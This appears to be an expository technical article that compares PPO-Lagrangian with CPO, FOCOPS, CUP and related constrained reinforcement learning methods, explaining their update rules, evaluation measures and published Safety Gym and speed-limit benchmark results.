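# How PPO-Lagrangian compares with CPO, FOCOPS, P3O, CUP and Sauté RL in safe reinforcement learning experiments

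## What PPO-Lagrangian does and what a comparison measures

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn more of a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, which counts unsafe events such as a robot entering a danger zone. The agent has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its cost under a limit. PPO-Lagrangian, the usual baseline in this field, is based on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm from 2017. It subtracts a penalty proportional to the cost from the reward and automatically adjusts the penalty's weight during training. Researchers have proposed many other methods for keeping cost under a limit, including CPO, FOCOPS, P3O, CUP and Sauté RL, and the evidence for each comes largely from experiments that compare it with PPO-Lagrangian or a closely related method.

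### The constrained problem

The formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step the agent observes a state and picks an action; the environment returns a reward and a cost and moves to a new state. A policy, π, is the agent's rule for picking: it assigns a probability to every action in every state, and in practice a neural network computes it. Write J_R(π) for the total reward that π earns in an average episode and J_C(π) for the total cost. The problem is then to

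maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d, the cost limit, is a number that the designer chooses. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set d to 25 for Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks, and 25 has remained the customary figure. An episode there lasts 1,000 steps and an unsafe step normally costs 1, so the limit tolerates unsafe behaviour in 2.5% of steps.

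The limit applies only to the average cost per episode, so a policy that incurs no cost in half of its episodes and a cost of 50 in the other half exactly meets a limit of 25.

A simpler approach is to multiply the cost by a fixed weight and subtract it from the reward, but Ray and colleagues object that a designer cannot work out the right weight beforehand. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained PPO with 25 fixed weights, from 0.1 to 10, on each of eight robot tasks, and found that the best weight depends heavily on the task and the chosen cost limit.

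PPO-Lagrangian searches for the weight while it trains. The weight is the Lagrange multiplier, λ, and it enters through the function

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Training updates the policy to increase L and the multiplier λ to decrease it, so λ rises when cost exceeds d and falls otherwise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violation. In *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the cost is the power a vehicle draws. Training adjusts λ to a suitable energy penalty for each vehicle and task, whereas an ordinary PPO controller needs a penalty set by hand.

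### One round of training

At the start of each round, the agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes (30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, for the simpler robots in Safety Gym) and records what happens. The average episode cost in the batch is the estimate of J_C.

PPO-Lagrangian estimates two advantages for each action, A for reward and A_C for cost. An advantage is how much more reward or cost the action leads to than the policy's average action in the same state, so a positive A_C means more cost than usual. The algorithm estimates these advantages by training two additional networks, called critics, which predict the future reward and cost from a given state. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that two critics are better than one because a single critic trained on the penalised reward would go out of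 date whenever λ changed, and λ can change quickly.

Then the multiplier changes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

The step size η sets how strongly λ reacts, and the maximum keeps the penalty from turning into a bonus for unsafe behaviour.

Last comes the policy step. Every action in the batch receives the score A − λA_C, and PPO makes actions with positive scores more likely and actions with negative scores less likely. It has to do this cautiously, because the data come from the old policy and are a poor guide to a policy that behaves very differently. Methods of this family therefore limit how far one update may move the policy, and the region they allow is a trust region. PPO approximates one by clipping. Let r be the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and let S be the action's score. PPO maximises the average of

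min(r·S, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·S).

When ε is 0.2, a common setting, raising the probability of an action with a positive score by more than 20% brings no further gain, and neither does lowering the probability of an action with a negative score by more than 20%. TRPO-Lagrangian differs from PPO-Lagrangian only in this policy step, where it replaces clipping with an explicit bound on the distance between the old and new policies.

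Implementations differ in ways that results tables rarely show. The code in *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the open-source library SafePO, divides the score by 1 + λ. This keeps the score's sign and prevents a large λ from causing a very large policy update. The code in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, which documents another library, updates λ before the policy. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates λ after the policy, so the policy always trains with a λ that is one batch older.

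Two papers can report the same step size η and still update λ very differently, because they may use different optimisers. SafePO starts λ at 0.001 and sets η to 0.035, but it updates λ with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient. With an episode cost of 50 and a limit of 25, the plain rule would raise λ by 0.875, while Adam's first step would raise it by about 0.035, however large the violation.

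### A worked example: lag, oscillation and overcaution

In this example, the plain rule has d = 25, η = 0.01 and λ = 0.5. An action, perhaps a short cut through a danger zone, has a reward advantage of 1.0 and a cost advantage of 1.8. For simplicity, we assume that both advantages stay the same from batch to batch.

| Average episode cost in the batch | λ after the update | Score of the short cut |
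|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.65 | −0.17 |
| 20 | 0.60 | −0.08 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.01 |

The score starts at 1.0 − 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.10, so training favours the short cut. A batch with a cost of 40 exceeds the limit by 15 and adds 0.15 to λ, which makes the score negative. The next batch has a cost of 20, five below the limit, but this lowers λ by only 0.05, so the update still makes the short cut less likely. The score turns positive again only after a second batch at 20. If the later batches had each had a cost of 24, λ would have taken ten batches to fall as far.

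This lag follows from the form of the rule. As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past violations, counting slack as negative. Control engineers call this integral control, and Stooke and colleagues used the analogy to explain why training oscillates. λ keeps rising while cost is above the limit d, even if cost is already falling, so the penalty is largest just as cost drops to the limit. This pushes cost well below d. λ then falls until cost rises past the limit again, when the penalty is smallest. Stooke and colleagues observed overshoot or oscillation in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried.

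A larger step size η can stop the cost from oscillating, but it can also lower the reward. In a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, Stooke and colleagues raised η from 0.001 to 0.1 and the oscillations disappeared. The final reward also fell, because the multiplier jumped between extremes from one batch to the next and left the agent few steady periods in which to learn the task. Theory also favors a smaller η, since the convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. But a slow multiplier allows many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

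The plain update rule can also make an agent overcautious, because λ can rise much faster than it falls. Cost cannot be negative, so λ can drop by at most ηd in one update, or 0.25 in the example, while its increases have no comparable limit. One batch with a cost of 200 adds 1.75, which takes seven batches with zero cost to undo. An agent that incurs high costs early in training can therefore spend a long time under a heavier penalty than its later behaviour warrants, and may learn to do very little.

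The right η also depends on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the best policy does not change, but λ has to grow ten times as large to have the same effect, which takes far longer if η stays the same. Step sizes tuned on one task may therefore work poorly on another.

Stooke and colleagues proposed PID control, which adds two terms to the accumulated sum, one for the current violation and one for any recent rise in cost. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by estimating the disturbances that the changing policy causes, so that λ can offset them early. Most comparisons list such variants separately and use the name PPO-Lagrangian for the plain integral rule, but *TCRL* (2026) uses it for a version with a PID multiplier.

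### Final reward, final cost and the cost of training

Ray and colleagues recommend three measures, and most later comparisons report at least the first two:

- final reward, the average total reward per episode at the end of training;
- final cost, the average total cost per episode at the end of training;
- cost rate, the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of steps.

The last of these matters if the agent learns in the real world, where a collision early in training can do as much harm as a later one. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) uses much the same measures. Papers also define "final" differently. Spoor and colleagues average over the last 5% of training, while *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a fast benchmark that runs on graphics processors, tests the finished policy on 128 new episodes.

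A method can do well on one measure and poorly on another because reward and safety often conflict. In most of these tasks, an agent that stands still has a low final cost and a low cost rate but earns no reward. An agent that takes risks while exploring may find a route that is both safe and high in reward, but it will have had collisions while learning it.

Tomilin and colleagues measured this directly at the easiest of their three difficulty levels. They scored how early each method reached high reward, on a scale where the best final performer's reward counts as 1. P3O, a later penalty method, averaged 0.59, against 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for its PID variant. On two of the eight tasks, no method exceeded the cost limit during training. P3O exceeded it the most on all but one of the others. On the task where a humanoid must walk without exceeding a speed limit, P3O's average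 overshoot was larger than the cost limit itself. Yet P3O and both Lagrangian methods finished that task within the cost limit, so a table of final results would not show this difference.

Cost rate doesn't show how much cost varies between episodes. A run whose episode cost alternates between 0 and 50 has the same cost rate as one that stays at 25. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which is serious for a method prone to oscillation. Some papers therefore count only the cost above the limit. With a limit of 25, the steady run scores zero and the alternating run averages 12.5 per episode.

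Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, make a different criticism, that totals don't distinguish one long stay in a danger zone from many brief touches of its edge. They propose tracking the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, which few comparisons do.

### Ranking the results

Comparisons use several measures, so they need a rule for ranking policies. Under the common rule, from Ray and colleagues, any policy over the cost limit ranks below every policy within it, whatever their rewards. Between two policies within the limit that were trained equally long, one ranks higher if it is better on final reward or cost rate and no worse on the other. Often neither ranks higher, because one has a higher reward and the other incurred less cost during training. Tomilin and colleagues avoid such ties by choosing the policy with the highest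 reward among those with a cost under 25, and they report violations during training separately.

The first part of the rule is easy to defend, since a limit isn't a limit if a high reward can make up for exceeding it. But it particularly disadvantages PPO-Lagrangian. The multiplier steers cost towards d rather than below it, so the final cost tends to hover around the limit, and small fluctuations decide which side it ends on. Spoor and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 25 and ten seeds (training runs that differ only in their random numbers) per task, and its average cost exceeded the limit on four of eight tasks. The excess ranged from 0.35 to 2.75, and a strict reading of the rule ranks all four results below a robot that never moves.

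Ray and colleagues relax this requirement when they average over many tasks, accepting violations "within noise of zero". Averages can also hide violations in individual runs. On a task in which the robot circles inside a boundary, PPO-Lagrangian's mean cost in the same experiments was 19.94, well below the limit, but the standard deviation across seeds was 7.73, so a run one standard deviation above the mean would have exceeded the limit.

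## CPO's early win and the Safety Gym reversal

PPO-Lagrangian lags because it carries its penalty weight over from one batch to the next. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) instead computes a new weight at every update from the latest batch alone. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced CPO in *Constrained Policy Optimization* as a way to keep every policy near the limit during training, and in their experiments it held the limit more consistently than a Lagrangian baseline. Two years later, the Safety Gym study, which Achiam co-wrote, found that Lagrangian methods held the limit more consistently than CPO.

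### How CPO updates a policy

CPO looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that stay close to the current one and have a cost of at most d. The agent has not run any of these candidates, so CPO estimates their costs from the current batch. To the measured cost J_C, it adds a correction based on the average cost advantage of the candidate's actions in the states that the current policy visited. This estimate works well for small policy changes and worse for large ones, so CPO needs a trust region.

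For a neural network even this search is too expensive, and CPO simplifies it further. Let x be the change in the network's parameters, g and b the gradients of reward and cost, and c = J_C − d the current violation, which is negative when there is slack. CPO treats reward and cost as linear in x and the distance between the old and new policies as quadratic:

maximise g·x subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ x·Hx ≤ δ.

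The matrix H describes how strongly the policy's behaviour responds to changes in the parameters, and δ sets the size of the trust region. If some step satisfies both conditions, the best one is

x = (1/μ) H⁻¹(g − λb), with λ = max(0, (g·H⁻¹b + μc) / (b·H⁻¹b)).

Here λ is the penalty weight, as in PPO-Lagrangian, and μ scales the step to fit the trust region.

For a network with 10,000 parameters, H has 100 million entries, which makes it too large to invert at every update. CPO instead approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b with the conjugate gradient method, which works by repeatedly multiplying H by vectors. It then uses the batch to estimate the new policy's cost and its distance from the old policy, and shortens the step until both are acceptable.

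When the cost is so high that no step within the trust region can bring it back to the limit, CPO ignores reward and takes a recovery step that lowers the estimated cost as far as the trust region allows.

A policy with two parameters shows how λ behaves. In this example, H is the identity matrix and δ = 0.5, so a step can be at most 1 long. The reward gradient is (3, 4), the cost gradient is (0, 5) and the limit is 25.

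| Cost in the batch | λ | Step | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | (0.60, 0.80) | 24 |
| 23 | 0.54 | (0.92, 0.40) | 25 |
| 27 | 1.06 | (0.92, −0.40) | 25 |
| 35 | recovery step | (0, −1) | 30 |

At a cost of 20, the best step for reward adds only 4 to the cost, so CPO needs no penalty. At a cost of 27, it needs a λ of 1.06 and applies it immediately. PPO-Lagrangian's plain update rule, with a step size of 0.01, would raise its λ by 0.02 on the same batch.

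Achiam and colleagues also proved a limit on how badly an update can go wrong. The new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ)·γε / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that gives later costs less weight, and ε is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. This is a weak guarantee in practice. With the settings from their experiments, γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 5,600 times ε, so an ε of just 0.01 would allow a violation of 56. The case for CPO therefore rests mainly on experiments.

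### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues used two tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a circle but must stay inside a strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it collects apples and must avoid bombs. A point mass and a four-legged "ant" trained on both tasks, and a humanoid trained on Circle only. The cost limits were 5 or 10 for Circle and 0.1 or 0.2 for Gather. They ran five seeds for the point mass and ten for the others.

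The baseline, primal-dual optimization (PDO), updates its multiplier λ by the same rule as PPO-Lagrangian, with a constant step size. Achiam and colleagues gave it the same trust region and line search as CPO, so the two methods differed only in how they set λ. PDO therefore closely resembles TRPO-Lagrangian.

They also added a safety margin to the cost, which they call cost shaping. The margin is the probability, predicted by a separate network, that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state. They used cost shaping in every environment except the point-mass version of Gather, and where they used it, the learning curves show the shaped cost.

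CPO kept cost close to the limit in all five environments. PDO usually ended within the limit too, but it often over- or undercorrected during training. With the ant on Circle, PDO stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass safe but could greatly reduce its reward.

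The experiments successfully isolate the effect of recomputing λ, but they test the alternative, PDO, only lightly. Achiam and colleagues tried two multiplier step sizes, 0.001 and 0.01, and reported the better one, 0.01, for every task, although the tasks have very different scales. On Gather with the point mass, a policy that hits one bomb per episode exceeds the limit by 0.9, so each update adds 0.009 to the multiplier. An apple is worth 10, so at that rate it would take more than 1,000 updates for the penalty for a bomb to match the reward for an apple. A larger step size might have helped PDO there.

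### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues tested CPO on Safety Gym, a much larger set of tasks. It has three robots: Point, which moves in a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs and twelve joints. Each robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box, at two levels of hazard density, for a total of 18 environments. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe route. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, all with a cost limit of 25 and three seeds.

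To average over such different tasks, Ray and colleagues divided each result by that of ordinary PPO, which ignores cost:

- normalised return = J_R / J_R(PPO)
- normalised violation = max(0, J_C − d) / max(10⁻⁶, J_C(PPO) − d)
- normalised cost rate = ρ / ρ(PPO), where ρ is the cost rate.

A normalised violation of 0.5 therefore means that a method exceeded the limit by half as much as PPO did. The averages over all 18 environments were:

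| Measure | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 0.784 | 0.331 | 0.24 |
| Violation | 0.593 | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| Cost rate | 0.646 | 0.265 | 0.245 |

CPO lost this comparison only on safety. It earned more than three times as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian but far exceeded the limit, and under Ray and colleagues' rule, no amount of reward makes up for that. The Lagrangian methods came close to zero violation. They may even have been within the limit on average, because the formula counts every excess without offsetting it with results below the limit, so random fluctuation around the limit also produces a positive violation score.

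Doggo accounts for much of the gap. CPO's violation was 0.353 on Point and 0.361 on Car, but 1.065 on Doggo, where it exceeded the limit by more than PPO did. PPO-Lagrangian's violation on Doggo was only 0.021, but its return was 0.0, so it was safe without learning the task. TRPO-Lagrangian's return there was 0.054. Ordinary PPO learned to walk, but Ray and colleagues concluded that none of the constrained methods could reliably learn to walk safely.

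On the simpler robots, the Lagrangian methods earned meaningful reward while keeping cost within or near the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian did better than PPO-Lagrangian on Point, with a higher return (0.565 against 0.348), a lower violation and a slightly lower cost rate. The study is therefore better evidence for Lagrangian penalties in general than for PPO-Lagrangian in particular.

### Why the result changed

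PDO lost to CPO in 2017, but the very similar TRPO-Lagrangian beat CPO in 2019, so the choice between PPO and TRPO can't explain the reversal. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation error, and infer that the Safety Gym tasks are harder than the ones where CPO had succeeded.

Approximation error is a plausible cause because CPO has no way to correct later updates for past errors. If every update leaves the cost 4 higher than predicted, CPO will target 25 and get 29 every time. PPO-Lagrangian would increase λ after each batch until the measured cost came down. The accumulated sum that makes PPO-Lagrangian slow also corrects persistent errors, which is why Stooke and colleagues kept it in their improved method.

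The 2017 paper reports such an error with the ant and the humanoid. One common way of estimating cost advantages greatly overstated the cost gradient, and CPO then took unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues fixed this by changing one of the estimator's settings, using a small search to choose the value. In the two-parameter example, if the true cost gradient were (0, 2.5) instead of (0, 5), the step meant to lower the cost from 27 to 25 would lower it only to 26.

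Later evidence supports the idea that difficulty matters. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark with a wider range of robots, found that CPO-type methods learned safe policies for simple robots but struggled once tasks passed a certain complexity. Their reward stayed close to that of unconstrained training while their safety got worse. Lagrangian methods were the safest overall, though they struggled to earn reward with robot arms. The Safety Gym results fit this pattern when the robot becomes more complex, but not clearly when hazards become denser. CPO's normalised violation was 0.757 at the easier level and 0.428 at the harder one, but these scores are on different scales because PPO's violations are larger at the harder level.

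The missing cost shaping is probably a smaller factor. Ray and colleagues left out the network that predicts danger, which had given CPO a safety margin in 2017. But CPO still came close to satisfying the limit when Achiam and colleagues removed the network, and on Gather with the point mass it tracked the limit almost exactly. The omission is therefore unlikely to explain a violation more than half as large as PPO's. Running CPO with shaping on Safety Gym would settle the question, but neither study did this.

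Tuning is harder to rule out. Ray and colleagues set the parameters of each class of algorithm by hand and warn that the results don't show the best each can do. CPO was evidently sensitive to its cost estimates, so a more careful search might have narrowed the gap. But Achiam, one of CPO's inventors, helped run the test, which makes simple neglect unlikely. In his dissertation, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), he wrote that Safety Gym allowed his group "to find the limits of CPO", and that this led them to work on Lagrangian methods instead.

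### Damping the oscillation with PID control

The Lagrangian methods won on final cost, but their cost still tended to oscillate during training. PID control, the remedy that Stooke and colleagues proposed, computes after each batch

- the current violation, P = J_C − d
- the accumulated violation, I ← max(0, I + P)
- the latest rise in cost, D = max(0, J_C − previous J_C)

and sets

λ = max(0, K_P·P + K_I·I + K_D·D).

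With K_P and K_D at zero, this is essentially the ordinary Lagrangian rule. The proportional term, K_P·P, raises the penalty as soon as cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as cost drops below. In the earlier example, a batch with a cost of 40 raised λ from 0.50 to 0.65, and the next batch, with a cost of 20, lowered it only to 0.60. With K_P = 0.02, λ would rise to 0.95 and then fall to 0.50. The derivative term, K_D·D, raises the penalty when cost is rising, even if cost is below the limit, so it can act before a violation. It is zero when cost falls, so it doesn't weaken the penalty just because the agent is getting safer.

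On the Doggo button task, the proportional term damped the oscillations at four different cost limits. Stooke and colleagues then varied K_I over several orders of magnitude in four environments, with four runs per setting, and measured the total violation during training. The proportional term reduced this total in every environment when K_I was below 0.1. On Doggo's harder goal task, it also reached combinations of high reward and low total violation that the ordinary rule didn't reach at any K_I. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on the button task.

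These comparisons are fair to the ordinary rule, since both versions used the same network and training code. But they don't show that PID control solves the tasks that PPO-Lagrangian had failed. The cost limit was 50 on Doggo's goal task and up to 200 on its button task, compared with 25 in the original benchmark. The policy network also had memory, unlike those of Ray and colleagues.

Stooke and colleagues separately addressed the dependence on reward scale by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. Training on Point's easier goal task then looked nearly identical whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

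### How much the settings matter

Other studies confirm that Lagrangian methods depend heavily on how fast the multiplier λ changes. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* varied λ's step size on a task where a car must respect a speed limit, and found that an oscillating λ visibly distorted the learning curves. The effect was stronger in a method that uses a network to predict a separate λ for each state.

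Advice on whether to raise or lower the step size is less consistent. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym, warns that a high step size causes excessive oscillation. Stooke and colleagues found that a higher step size reduced oscillation in the cost but not in the multiplier, so the two papers may be describing different quantities. *Safety-Gymnasium* also cautions that each of the three PID gains can harm training if it is too large, so PID control replaces one sensitive setting with three that may need tuning.

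The choice of cost limit also matters. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor et al., October 2025) found that even within one task, some cost limits restricted the agent much more than others.

In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues tried to make the multiplier less dependent on tuning by using active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a method from control engineering. It differs from PID control in two ways. First, after each batch it updates a running estimate, called an observer, of how the cost is drifting for reasons other than λ, such as the policy's own learning, and adjusts λ to compensate. Second, its target starts at the agent's initial cost and falls smoothly to the final limit d, which avoids a sudden jump in the penalty early in training.

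They compared the three multiplier rules on top of PPO, with the following averages over training:

| Task and rule | Share of training in violation | Average violation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush, ordinary | 68% | 21.5 | 43.4 |
| CarPush, PID | 62% | 12.4 | 33.7 |
| CarPush, ADRC | 42% | 11.7 | 29.2 |
| RacecarGoal, ordinary | 81% | 31.2 | 54.2 |
| RacecarGoal, PID | 72% | 27.1 | 49.0 |
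| RacecarGoal, ADRC | 47% | 12.3 | 30.1 |

ADRC did best on every measure. Zhang and colleagues report reductions of "up to" 74% in how often violations occur and 89% in their size, but the reductions in the table, relative to the ordinary rule, are about 40% in frequency and 46% to 61% in size. Results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 11 to 25 percentage points for the share of training in violation. On CarPush, ADRC and PID are practically tied on the size of violations.

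The gradual target seems to reduce the frequency of violations more than the observer does. In a separate test on RacecarGoal, the full method was in violation for 33% of training, compared with 54% without the observer's contribution and 65% without the gradual target.

Zhang and colleagues describe ADRC as robust to its settings because every value they tried beat both older rules. But on RacecarGoal, changing one gain from 0.01 to 1 raised the share of training spent violating the safety constraint from 20% to 70%, close to the PID rule's 79%.

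## FOCOPS, P3O, CUP and Sauté RL against the baseline

PID and ADRC control change only how PPO-Lagrangian updates its multiplier. Four methods from 2020 to 2022 change other parts of the algorithm. FOCOPS and CUP use a different policy step, P3O uses a fixed penalty weight, and Sauté RL gives every episode its own cost budget instead of limiting the average cost across episodes. Each method's inventors ran the original comparison with PPO-Lagrangian.

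### FOCOPS: solve for the policy, then fit the network

CPO searches only among policies that its network can represent, which is why it needs linear approximations and the large matrix H. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, start without the network. Suppose the agent could assign any probability to any action in any state. CPO's problem, with its limits on cost and on distance from the current policy π_k, then has the solution

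π*(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) · exp((A − νA_C) / λ).

Here ν is the cost multiplier, written λ in PPO-Lagrangian. In FOCOPS, λ is a temperature, and a larger λ keeps π* closer to π_k.

The inner bracket is the same score that PPO-Lagrangian uses. The shortcut in the earlier example has a score of 0.10 when ν is 0.5. At a temperature of 1.5, FOCOPS multiplies the shortcut's probability by exp(0.10/1.5), or 1.07, and then rescales all probabilities to sum to one. If ν rises to 0.65, the factor drops to 0.89.

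A network usually can't reproduce π* exactly, so FOCOPS trains it to come as close as possible. The gradient has two parts. One makes actions more or less likely according to their scores, as in PPO-Lagrangian, and the other pulls the network back towards π_k. FOCOPS also skips any state in which the policy has already moved too far from π_k. It needs only gradients, so it doesn't use the matrix H.

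Finding the exact ν for each batch would require a second optimisation with a sum over all possible actions, which takes too much computation, so FOCOPS takes one gradient step instead. That gradient includes the average cost advantage of π*, which is unknown because the agent has never run π*. Zhang and colleagues set it to zero because π* is close to π_k and a policy's average advantage over itself is zero. This leaves PPO-Lagrangian's plain update rule, with the multiplier capped at ν_max.

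### The FOCOPS experiments

Zhang and colleagues used eight tasks with ten seeds each. In six of them, a simulated robot has to move under a speed limit, set at half the speed an ordinary PPO agent reaches after a million steps. The cost is the robot's speed. The other two are Circle tasks like those from the CPO paper, with a cost limit of 50. The table gives the final reward, with the final cost in brackets.

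| Task and cost limit | FOCOPS | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 103.12 | 1830.0 (102.75) | 1291.4 (98.78) | 1406.0 (100.25) |
| HalfCheetah, 151.99 | 1612.2 (152.36) | 1141.3 (151.53) | 1470.8 (150.05) |
| Hopper, 82.75 | 1953.4 (81.84) | 1433.8 (81.29) | 1167.1 (80.39) |
| Humanoid, 20.14 | 4529.7 (18.63) | 471.3 (18.89) | 3952.7 (15.83) |
| Swimmer, 24.52 | 31.94 (25.29) | 29.73 (24.72) | 20.31 (23.88) |
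| Walker2d, 81.89 | 2485.9 (81.27) | 2074.4 (81.7) | 1040.0 (78.12) |
| Ant-Circle, 50 | 965.9 (49.9) | 637.4 (50.4) | 390.9 (50.0) |
| Humanoid-Circle, 50 | 1106.1 (49.9) | 1024.5 (50.3) | 671.0 (47.9) |

FOCOPS earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on every task. The gain was nearly tenfold on Humanoid and between 7% and 52% on the other tasks. PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward than CPO on three of the six speed-limit tasks and on both Circle tasks.

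Ray and colleagues' strict ranking rule would change some of these results. FOCOPS is slightly over the cost limit on HalfCheetah and Swimmer, so CPO would win both. PPO-Lagrangian is over the limit on Swimmer and both Circle tasks, so it would lose all three to CPO. But each excess is smaller than the 95% margin of error on the cost, so these are weak grounds for a ranking. CPO stayed within the limit on all eight tasks, unlike on Safety Gym.

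PPO-Lagrangian's poor result on Humanoid was probably due to its policy step or its code rather than its multiplier. TRPO-Lagrangian used the same kind of multiplier with the same step size, 0.01, and earned a return of 4062.4 at a cost of 19.23 on the same task.

*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) doesn't make clear how its PPO-Lagrangian baseline was implemented. The formula in its appendix clips only the reward term, whereas the usual version clips the combined reward and cost. In the reviews published by NeurIPS, one referee found the implementation of both Lagrangian baselines "not entirely clear" and suspected that, without the trust region, their gradients might look very similar to those of FOCOPS.

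Zhang and colleagues tuned FOCOPS and both Lagrangian methods fairly evenly. They tried six values of the cap ν_max for each method and kept the best. They also tuned a temperature for FOCOPS, but other temperatures lowered its performance by 7.4% on average, which is too little to explain most of its gains.

They also took the best seed of each method and ran the trained agent on ten new seeds. FOCOPS again had the highest reward on five of the six speed-limit tasks, but its average cost now exceeded the limit on three of them. Selecting the best of ten runs favours lucky ones, so we should expect somewhat worse results on new seeds.

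### CUP: improve the reward, then repair the cost

Yang, Ji and colleagues presented CUP in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* at NeurIPS 2022. CUP splits each policy update into two steps. The first uses PPO's clipped objective to improve reward, ignoring cost. The second looks for the policy closest to this improved one among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. In the earlier example, the first step would make the short cut more likely because its reward advantage is positive, and the second would make it less likely again if the improved policy's estimated cost exceeded the limit.

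To carry out the second step, CUP minimises

distance from the improved policy + ν × estimated violation.

Here ν is again a Lagrange multiplier updated by gradient steps. The exact gradient contains the new policy's average cost advantage, but Yang and colleagues explain in the supplement that they treat this term as zero because the policy changes so little. FOCOPS uses the same approximation and arrives at the same simple update rule for ν.

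FOCOPS and CUP both keep the Lagrange multiplier. They still add up past violations, and nothing in their update rules removes the lag this causes. If they beat PPO-Lagrangian, the improvement comes from the new policy step or better settings, so their results are not evidence against multipliers and may even support them, since they show a simple multiplier working well with a different policy step.

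CUP also has a bound on how far an update can exceed the limit. This bound improves on CPO's by covering generalised advantage estimation, the usual way of estimating advantages in practice. But it grows with the number of possible states, and a robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many. The bound therefore doesn't help with the robot tasks in the paper, so the case for CUP rests on its experiments.

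Yang and colleagues compared the methods on five of the tasks from the FOCOPS paper, again with ten seeds and almost the same limits:

| Task and cost limit | CUP | FOCOPS | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 103 | 1743.7 (99.1) | 1662.5 (101.3) | 1012.0 (112.5) |
| Hopper, 83 | 2025.6 (80.0) | 1687.7 (102.3) | 1010.2 (83.3) |
| Swimmer, 24.5 | 33.4 (23.3) | 28.2 (26.5) | 35.6 (54.9) |
| Humanoid, 20 | 1066.8 (19.9) | 542.5 (20.0) | 322.1 (22.9) |
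| Humanoid-Circle, 50 | 768.7 (48.2) | 713.0 (47.7) | 243.4 (41.2) |

CUP stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks and had the highest reward of the methods that did. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on four tasks, including Swimmer, where its cost was more than twice the limit.

PPO-Lagrangian's lower cap on the multiplier may explain the Swimmer result. The supplement lists a cap of 1 for PPO-Lagrangian and 2 for CUP and FOCOPS. With the listed step size of 0.01, a violation of 30 adds 0.3 to the multiplier per batch under the plain rule, so the multiplier would reach a cap of 1 after four batches. After that, the penalty could not grow even if the robot kept speeding.

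On Safety Gym, the results in the supplement are less favourable to CUP. The limit was 25 for all four tasks.

| Task | CUP | FOCOPS | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 23.74 (24.74) | 12.46 (34.67) | 16.17 (21.82) | 19.23 (28.20) |
| Point, button | 19.52 (26.67) | 8.36 (18.56) | 4.74 (30.37) | 5.39 (25.15) |
| Car, goal | 27.41 (30.81) | 17.73 (25.50) | 19.93 (29.64) | 17.78 (23.00) |
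| Car, button | 12.12 (29.41) | 9.47 (19.60) | 0.41 (16.23) | 0.48 (23.17) |

CUP has the highest reward of these four methods on every task, but its average cost is within the limit only on the first task. Under the strict rule, FOCOPS would rank first on both button tasks, and TRPO-Lagrangian would rank first on Car's goal task because it is the only method within the limit there.

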